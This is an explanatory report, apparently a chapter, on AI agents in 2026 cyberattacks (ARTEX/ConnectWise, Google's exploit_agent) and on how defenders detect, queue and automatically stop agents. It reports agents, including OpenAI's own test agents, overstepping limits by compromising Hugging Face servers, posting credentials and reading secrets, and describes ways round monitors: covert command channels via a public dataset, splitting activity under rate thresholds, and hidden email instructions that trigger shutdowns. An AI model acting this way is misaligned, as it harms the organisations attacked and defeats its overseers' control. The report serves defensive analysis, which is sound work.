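According to Microsoft's summary, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), the group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 attempts per minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft's cloud. The quoted sentence seems to combine two activities that IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) describes separately.

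From 10 to 14 October, the attackers tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. They made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed. Failures peaked at 2,900 a minute, but the attackers could not have kept up that rate for more than about 38 minutes on any day, since even the busiest day had only about 111,000 failures.

The stolen application credentials worked much better, but at a slower pace. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, roughly one a second. It also includes counts from Huntress, a security company that investigated the attack.

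| Number | What it counts | Source of the count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,900 a minute | Failed password guesses at eight organisations, at the peak | Microsoft |
| More than 2,250 | Tenants that the attackers tried to enter | Microsoft |
| 162 | Tenants with confirmed unauthorised sign-ins by 16 October | Huntress |
| Almost 1,000 | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' address a day later | Huntress |
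| More than 300 | Tenants in that group where the attackers apparently got in | Huntress |

Some accounts of the FBI's 13 November warning about ARTEX describe the 2,250 attempts as successes. *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse* says that the compromise "enabled access" to 2,250 tenants. But an FBI statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) mentions only "attempted authentication". Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed and that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers took data. The published counts support at most several hundred compromised tenants, although Huntress may not have seen them all.

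The FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Microsoft reports the same for several of Storm-0940's attacks. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) cites security experts who stress that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average. It also can't be taken as the length of the whole ConnectWise attack, because nobody has said when the attackers stole the credentials.

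### How much of the ConnectWise attack needed AI

Microsoft says that AI agents working for the attackers used the stolen credentials. Huntress saw that the sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign of "a script working from a target list". An agent could have written or started such a script, but so could a person. Ordinary software has long been able to guess passwords or try stolen credentials at this speed, so the speed alone is weak evidence of what the agents did.

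Agents would be more useful after a sign-in, when the next step depends on what the intruder finds. In some tenants, the attackers explored the directory, added their own credentials so they could return, and changed who held powerful roles. The published accounts do not separate the steps that agents chose from those that a person ordered. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* says that ARTEX needs little human involvement once someone has set the objective, and Microsoft describes it in much the same way. Both describe what the program can do, but neither measures how Storm-0940 used it.

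The attack was easy to detect. On 15 October, Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role in one tenant, and Microsoft's Defender has a specific alert for this behaviour. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). The company published an advisory on the 16th and took Cloud Backup and two related services offline. By then the attackers had entered at least 162 tenants.

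This evidence is stronger than the evidence about GTG-1002, because ConnectWise, Microsoft and Huntress each observed part of the attack. However, ConnectWise agreed with the attribution partly because of intelligence from Microsoft, so its agreement is not fully independent. Microsoft is also the main source for the claim that agents did the work.

### Other attacks with ARTEX

Amazon has more direct evidence of ARTEX agents at work. From 3 October to 5 November, its decoy servers captured records from the agents themselves, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). In the largest campaign, agents hunted for credentials to AI services, and further hunting ran on models billed to the stolen accounts. Once set up, the campaign could grow at little cost to the operator. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*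 (2026) reports that thieves using stolen access to AI services have left victims with charges of more than $100,000 in a day.

In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX against financial institutions and took personal information about some 67,000 people. The institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) adds that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly using ARTEX, on more than 90 other organisations.

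Reports differ on how many of these attacks succeed. iAfrica reports that Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4%. *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike, and the larger number may be the number of organisations attacked rather than breached. A low success rate would not necessarily discourage an attacker, because another attempt requires very few resources.

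### Google's discovery of exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent in its quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). When a company releases a security patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. exploit_agent did this with several agents running on a mix of commercial and locally hosted models. Help Net Security explains that it compared versions of popular web applications, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, without a person having to approve the attack.

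Google found the system because its operator had left a server open to the internet. The server also held stolen data and scripts for use after a break-in. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one labelled the keys for the language models as belonging to an "exploit_agent pilot". Records on the server suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

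The operator's identity is unknown. Otto (2026) calls the hackers Russian-speaking in the headline *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, but the comments show only that somebody who worked on the file wrote Russian. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* raises a more serious limitation, which is that Google does not say how many organisations the operator attacked or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent led to the theft of the data. The server is good evidence that somebody built and used the system, but weaker evidence that it worked well, and the word "pilot" would be consistent with a trial.

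Such a system also may not succeed often. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online, which Google attributes to language models. A person who tests exploits before using them would discard these, while a system that launches them automatically will fail more often but can try the next website.

The August attacks on PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, show more clearly how fast such attacks can move. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that security researchers had working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Attackers then used AI to build and test exploits, choose targets and attack hundreds of organisations. Google also reports that one attacker took control of an organisation's whole Windows network within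 minutes of first getting in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, notes that a patch becomes public at once but protects only those who have installed it.

### What was new about it

Google says it saw attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". This is compatible with Anthropic's announcement a year earlier of the first large AI-orchestrated attack, and with the preceding months of attacks with ARTEX, because they concern different steps.

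| Attack | What people did | What agents did without approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Chose targets, approved the move to exploitation, decided what data to take | Most of the searching, code writing and sorting of data |
| Theft of credentials (spring 2026) | Broke into a company's cloud systems and wrote the agents' instructions | Scanned for flaws, fixed errors and changed network addresses |
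| ConnectWise (October 2026) | Set the objective; the rest is unclear | Sign-ins with stolen credentials, according to Microsoft |
| exploit_agent (reported November 2026) | Built the system and apparently chose the kind of target | Found the flaw, wrote the exploit and launched it |

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the spring 2026 case, in which attackers planned, built and ran a campaign in less than six hours and collected thousands of credentials. In September, Google still said it had not seen a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets. It had seen a pipeline, exploit_agent, that ran from a published patch to an attempted break-in.

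That is a real change from GTG-1002, where a person approved the move to exploitation. But it covers only part of an attack, and there may have been earlier examples, since Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee calls it the first "that we identified". The Hugging Face intrusion was earlier, but no attacker directed it, so Google's claim doesn't cover it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so Google does not think exploit_agent was one. Google's short public announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, leaves out this distinction and promotes the company's security products.

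Google also found that attackers' current tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that defenders can recognise. However, defenders may not be able to use this evidence in time.

### Attacks by agents and attacks on trust

In the published accounts of GTG-1002, the ConnectWise compromise and exploit_agent, the agents belonged to the attackers, and most of the victims' systems were ordinary software. None of these accounts describes an attack on trust between agents like the ServiceNow and A2A demonstrations, in which the attacker got a victim's agent to act on text or messages that it should have checked.

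GTG-1002 deceived its own agent, Claude, about who was using it and why they wanted the work done. exploit_agent needed no trusted connection because it targeted flaws in websites that anyone could reach.

Only the ConnectWise attack depended on a trusted connection, in this case one between companies. Customers had delegated authority to ConnectWise's applications, and Microsoft's cloud accepted anyone who held the applications' credentials. ConnectWise wrote that "one trusted connection can open the door to many organizations". The attackers had stolen these credentials, so they passed the identity check. No program used the wrong party's authority by mistake, as Tymshare's compiler had.

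Narrower permissions would have limited the damage. A backup service has to read a customer's data, but it has little reason to make itself an administrator, as an application did in the tenant that Huntress examined. If customers had been able to withhold that permission, the attackers could still have read whatever the service backed up, but taking over the rest of the tenant or staying in it would have been harder.

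Combining logs from different organisations might also have helped, because the attackers signed in as ConnectWise's applications from the same range of network addresses they had used to guess passwords. A customer that saw only its own logs would have found a familiar application signing in with valid credentials. The 151,000 failed guesses were in the logs of eight other organisations, so only a company that could see many tenants' logs, as Microsoft can, could have connected the guesses to the sign-ins.

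## Why detection built for human attackers struggles with machine-speed attacks

Even a company that can see every relevant log has to act on it before the damage is done. A response is fast enough only if

logging + detection + assessment + decision + containment < time to harm

The time to harm and the time to respond both start at the attacker's first harmful action. Within the response time, logging is the delay before a record reaches the monitor, and containment is the time needed to carry out the decision, such as cutting off a machine. Agents shorten the time to harm much more than the time to respond, in which people still do most of the assessing and deciding.

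When the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure was attacked in September 2026, responding took far longer than detecting the intrusion. Attackers used two previously unknown flaws to get into the institute's ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian-language survey of recent security reports, the team detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to prepare a first response, and needed nine more to contain the attack. Detection took about 1% of the total time, so halving it would have saved less than ten minutes out of 28 hours.

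### OpenAI's one-hour limit and its own log

The rules OpenAI adopted after July allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. That hour does not include logging and detection beforehand or stopping the agents afterwards. The table compares the hour with intervals in OpenAI's log of the incident (times are in UTC).

| From | To | Time available | Does an hour fit? |
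| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent posts 14 Hugging Face user credentials (10 July, 09:41) | A Hugging Face server discloses production credentials (11 July, 04:38) | 18 h 57 min | Yes |
| An agent builds the dataset file that causes the disclosure (11 July, 03:12) | The same disclosure (04:38) | 1 h 26 min | Yes, narrowly |
| The disclosure (04:38) | The credentials appear on the agents' message board (05:04) | 26 min | No |
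| An agent runs its first command on one worker machine (11 July, 16:07) | Agents control several clusters | Under 13 h | Yes |
| An alert about OpenAI's own systems (19 July, 12:03) | Agents have read 956 secrets (14:43) | 2 h 40 min | Yes |

As far as the log shows, stopping one agent during those 26 minutes would have contained the credentials. Afterwards, responders would have had to stop every agent that could read the board, and Hugging Face would have had to replace the credentials. The two limits are maximums, so a quick team might have paused the agent in time. A team that used the full hour would have been 34 minutes too late. An alert at 03:12, when the agent built the file, would have given even that team enough time.

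Only the last row begins with an alert. Under the new limits, the pause would have been due by 13:03, more than four and a half hours before staff began stopping the tests.

The other cases divide similarly. An hour is shorter than the three hours or so that the fastest ARTEX intrusions took to reach administrator access, but longer than the four minutes in which attackers made more than 200 sign-ins with ConnectWise's credentials, or the roughly twelve minutes in which Microsoft's relay message went round six agents.

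### Figures from incident responders

Companies that investigate break-ins publish figures on how fast attackers move and how fast defenders detect them. A common measure for attackers is breakout time, the time between first entry and the move onto another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The usual measure for defenders is dwell time, or how long an intruder goes undetected. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the investigations that Google's Mandiant carried out in 2025. The table adds figures from ReliaQuest, as summarised in TechTarget's *News brief*, and from Palo Alto Networks.

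| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average breakout time, criminal groups | 29 minutes (2025) | 1 hour 58 minutes (2018) | CrowdStrike |
| Average time to lateral movement | 34 minutes (2025) | About 48 minutes (2024) | ReliaQuest |
| From entry to data theft, fastest cases | 72 minutes | About four times as long a year earlier | Palo Alto Networks |
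| Median time before one group hands access to another | 22 seconds (2025) | More than 8 hours (2022) | Mandiant |
| Median dwell time | 14 days (2025) | 11 days (2024) | Mandiant |
| Intrusions that the victim detected first | 52% (2025) | 43% (2024) | Mandiant |

Comparing 14 days with 29 minutes does not show that defenders are hundreds of times too slow. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get themselves hired as IT staff. Both groups want to stay hidden, and their median dwell time was 122 days, while the criminals in CrowdStrike's average want to move fast. Incident responders also mostly see attacks that got through, so these figures leave out many that defences stopped at once.

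The 1-10-60 rule, a target that defenders set themselves, gives a better comparison. Under the rule, a team should detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and deal with it within 60. If the three limits are added together, they total 71 minutes, which is shorter than the average breakout time in 2018 but more than twice the average in 2025.

AI agents explain little of this change. Kutscher explains that the hand-off can take 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of the investigations. People can also move quickly without agents. CrowdStrike reports that in one 2026 case, a criminal group that tricks victims by telephone went from taking over an account to stealing data in under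 five minutes.

More recent cases do involve agents. Amazon recorded an agent completing an attack on one of its decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. With weeks of 2026 still left, CrowdStrike had counted three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of the year as in the first. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

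CrowdStrike, Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks and ReliaQuest all sell detection or response services, so alarming figures help their business. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* quotes George Kurtz, the company's head, telling a conference in September that against attackers with AI "there is no breakout time". *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he made the case for CrowdStrike's own AI products in the same keynote. But CrowdStrike's own cases suggest that defenders do have some time, if only a few minutes.

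### Assumptions that agents break

Many alert rules count activity. A rule might flag any account that issues more than 200 commands in an hour, because a person rarely issues more than a few dozen. CrowdStrike estimates that an agent can issue about 1,500. If a company runs its own agents, they will trigger the rule all day, and staff will probably raise the limit, perhaps to 3,000. The rule will then miss an attacker's agent that issues 1,500. The attacker could also stay under the original limit by dividing the work among ten accounts that issue 150 commands each.

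Other tools learn each user's habits and flag departures from them, such as an accountant downloading source code at three in the morning. This works less well for agents, which may work at any hour and have fewer fixed habits. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its threat hunters now get 2.5 times as many leads from AI agents' activity as from manual activity, which makes it harder to tell attacks from normal agent behaviour. One remedy is to learn each agent's normal behaviour separately. In TechRadar's *Why self-running agents are creating the biggest security crisis of 2026* (2026), a manager at the security company ExtraHop gives the example of an agent that normally reads a database to write reports and suddenly tries to send a file to an outside address. Separate baselines should work for agents with narrow jobs. A coding or research agent does something new most days, so its baseline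 would either be very loose or produce constant alarms.

Defenders have also benefited from attackers' pauses. A person whose attempt fails has to read the error and think of another approach, which gives the defender time to close other routes. In a 2026 campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had five password hashes (the scrambled forms in which a system stores passwords) from a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a Windows network. The attackers used one agent to choose the tasks and another to carry them out, and they compromised at least 15 organisations in all.

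At Hugging Face, agents also avoided the wait for an operator to reconnect. They installed a script on compromised machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. The script fetched the commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site and uploaded the results there, so agents did not have to contact the machines directly. A monitor that flags connections to suspicious outside servers would not have flagged this exchange.

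Response plans often assume one intruder on one path, whom the team can shut out by isolating a machine and disabling an account. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that an attack proceeds in a line or that one person's attention limits it. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents developed three separate techniques against Hugging Face's dataset servers. One made a server return its own files, another read fragments of its memory, and the third ran commands, so blocking any one of them would have left the other two. In the IT Brew article that quotes Kurtz, Sam Rubin of Unit 42 described a current investigation in which an attacker's agents exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in ten hours, an average of one every 12 minutes. A team closing them one at a time, at half an hour each, would have closed 20 in that period. Rubin estimated that people would have taken a couple of weeks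 to carry out the same attack, but he did not name the victim, and nobody outside the investigation can check the count.

### The queue

Analysts usually work through alerts in a queue, which is manageable as long as alerts arrive no faster than people can clear them. If 60 alerts arrive each hour and the team clears 40, the queue grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 after an eight-hour shift. An alert that arrives then will wait four hours before anyone looks at it.

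In general, if a alerts arrive and the team clears c each hour, the wait after t hours is

wait = (a − c)t / c

Just 52 minutes into the shift, the wait reaches 26 minutes, which is how long one agent held Hugging Face's credentials. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes, so a limit like OpenAI's would run out before the assessment began.

Hiring enough staff to clear 60 alerts an hour would stop the queue from growing, but the 160 already waiting would remain. Clearing those too during the next shift would require handling 80 an hour, twice the team's original rate. Sorting by urgency helps more, provided the first signs of an attack look urgent, which they did not at Hugging Face. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as high priority because a second group may take over within seconds. That is sound advice for each alert, but if a team follows it for all of them, most of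 its queue becomes high priority.

### Telling a company's agents from an attacker's

A company that runs fast agents of its own can't identify hostile agents by their speed. If 500 legitimate agents and one hostile agent each issue 1,500 commands an hour, a rule that flags agents for speed will flag all 501, and 99.8% of its alerts will be false.

In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an attacker's agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He suggests checking whether the resources an agent uses and the operations it attempts fit its role, and what happened before and after. He also recommends watching for the few steps that most attacks require, such as gaining higher privileges or moving to another machine. An attacker usually can't get far without these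 steps, though it can vary nearly everything else.

An up-to-date list of the company's agents makes detection easier, since a fast agent that nobody can identify deserves attention whatever it is doing. The list doesn't help when an attacker takes over a listed agent or feeds it instructions, as in the ServiceNow attack. Because the agent's identity is genuine, defenders can only tell that something is wrong by checking whether it has gone beyond the limits of its task.

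Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* gives an invented example in which a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise a Japanese customer's engineering drawings. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, as the job requires, then requests one drawing that belongs to another customer. A monitor that counts files would raise an alarm during the legitimate work but would not flag one more request. A file service that checks which customer the vendor is working for can refuse the drawing without determining whether the cause is a mistake, a stolen password or an AI agent.

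### What still works against fast attackers

Agents mostly use methods that defenders already know. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks was new, and that the tools gave agents no capability that a typical attacker would lack. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports from the agency's annual review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. Rules for detecting these work against both people and agents, and fixing the underlying weaknesses works better. But according to Verizon, organisations took a median of 43 days in 2026 to fully fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32 the year before.

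Fast attacks can also be conspicuous. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, recent reports found that agents' attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity. One thief using stolen access to an AI service sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, which even a crude rate limit should catch. CrowdStrike also found several attackers' systems because the operators had mistakenly left folders of agent files open to the internet. Defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes, though. The agent that attacked Amazon's decoy produced 94 recorded events without a syntax error.

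Defenders can use agents too. Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, says Hugging Face's analysis agents worked through its log of about 17,000 events in roughly an hour, although Hugging Face claimed only that the analysis took hours instead of days. The agents shortened the investigation, but they did so after the team had recognised the intrusion. To help during an attack, they would have to run continuously and start with signals that nobody has yet judged important. The fake credentials that SANS recommends would save more time, because an alert from one needs almost no assessment. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems.

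### The costs of stopping agents automatically

Software that blocks an agent as soon as a monitor flags it cuts the decision and containment to seconds. It will also stop harmless work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what a false stop costs. If p is the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that a stop prevents and C the cost of a false stop, stopping automatically pays on average when

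pH > (1 − p)C

If 1% of alerts are real and each real one would lead to $500,000 of damage, preventing that damage is worth an average of $5,000 per alert. If pausing one agent by mistake costs $500, false stops cost an average of $495 per alert, so automatic pauses are worthwhile. If the software instead shuts down the whole system at a cost of $50,000, false stops cost an average of $49,500 per alert, and the company would do better to wait for a person. Automatic shutdowns would be worthwhile only if at least one alert in 11 were real.

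In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security similarly compares shutting down every agent to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault. He says most misbehaving agents are stuck in a loop, not attacking anyone. JetStream sells software that isolates and restarts single agents. It would have been of limited use in July once the credentials were on the board, because isolating the agent that found them would have left the others with access. A reasonable compromise is to automatically pause one agent and suspend its credentials, and to stop the whole group only when several agents trigger related alerts.

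The harm from a false stop also depends on the agent's work. OpenAI can restart a test it stopped by mistake, so it makes sense to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. But if an agent schedules hospital staff or keeps a payment system running, its owner needs a fallback, such as handing the work to a person, before letting software stop the agent.

Attackers could provoke the stops. Suppose a company cuts off any agent that tries three forbidden actions. An outsider who wants to disrupt its customer service could send emails with hidden instructions to open restricted files. The company would cut off the agents that obeyed, and the attacker would have shut down the service without breaking into anything. Someone could also set off a dozen harmless shutdowns in one part of a company to keep its responders busy while attacking another. None of the incidents described earlier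 worked this way, but an attacker would need only a way to reach the agents and a guess at the rule that triggers a stop.

Temporary stops make this less attractive, because a pause that ends after ten minutes unless a person extends it does limited damage. It also helps if larger stops require independent evidence, such as an unexpected login, in addition to a monitor's judgement of an agent's messages. The monitor needs protection too, because if it can shut down agents, an attacker who misleads it can also shut them down. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates AI systems for safety, warns in the same IT Brew article that attackers can exploit the way a monitor interprets logs.

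### Harms that a fast response can't prevent

Some actions do their harm immediately, so no response that begins afterwards can prevent it. Once an outsider has read customers' medical records, a company can't undo the disclosure, and it may not recover a payment. Other harm can still be prevented or reversed, since the company can replace a stolen password before anyone uses it, remove a new administrator account, or restore a deleted file from a backup. Eurasia Review describes a case that Microsoft published in November 2026, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting data from a cloud service that stores secrets. A security team could have met a five-minute target for answering alerts and still begun its investigation after the data was taken.

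A company can prevent such harm by reviewing an action before it runs or by making the action impossible. Review works only on agents that the company runs, because it can pause their tool calls. It could not have paused the calls made by GTG-1002's agents or those made with ConnectWise's credentials. For outside agents, the company has to enforce narrow permissions in the system that stores the data, as in the engineering drawings example.

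Permissions can't stop every harm either. The payment agent is allowed to pay invoices, so only a check before the transfer can catch the fake one. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send emails can still send the records to the wrong person.

Eurasia Review proposes a test for permissions. A company sets up harmless records for an outside supplier's agent, including some that fall outside the agent's task. It then checks whether the agent can finish the job without undue delay, and whether the system refuses every request for the out-of-task records before any of their contents are disclosed. The company should judge the result from the system's logs, not from the agent's account of its work.
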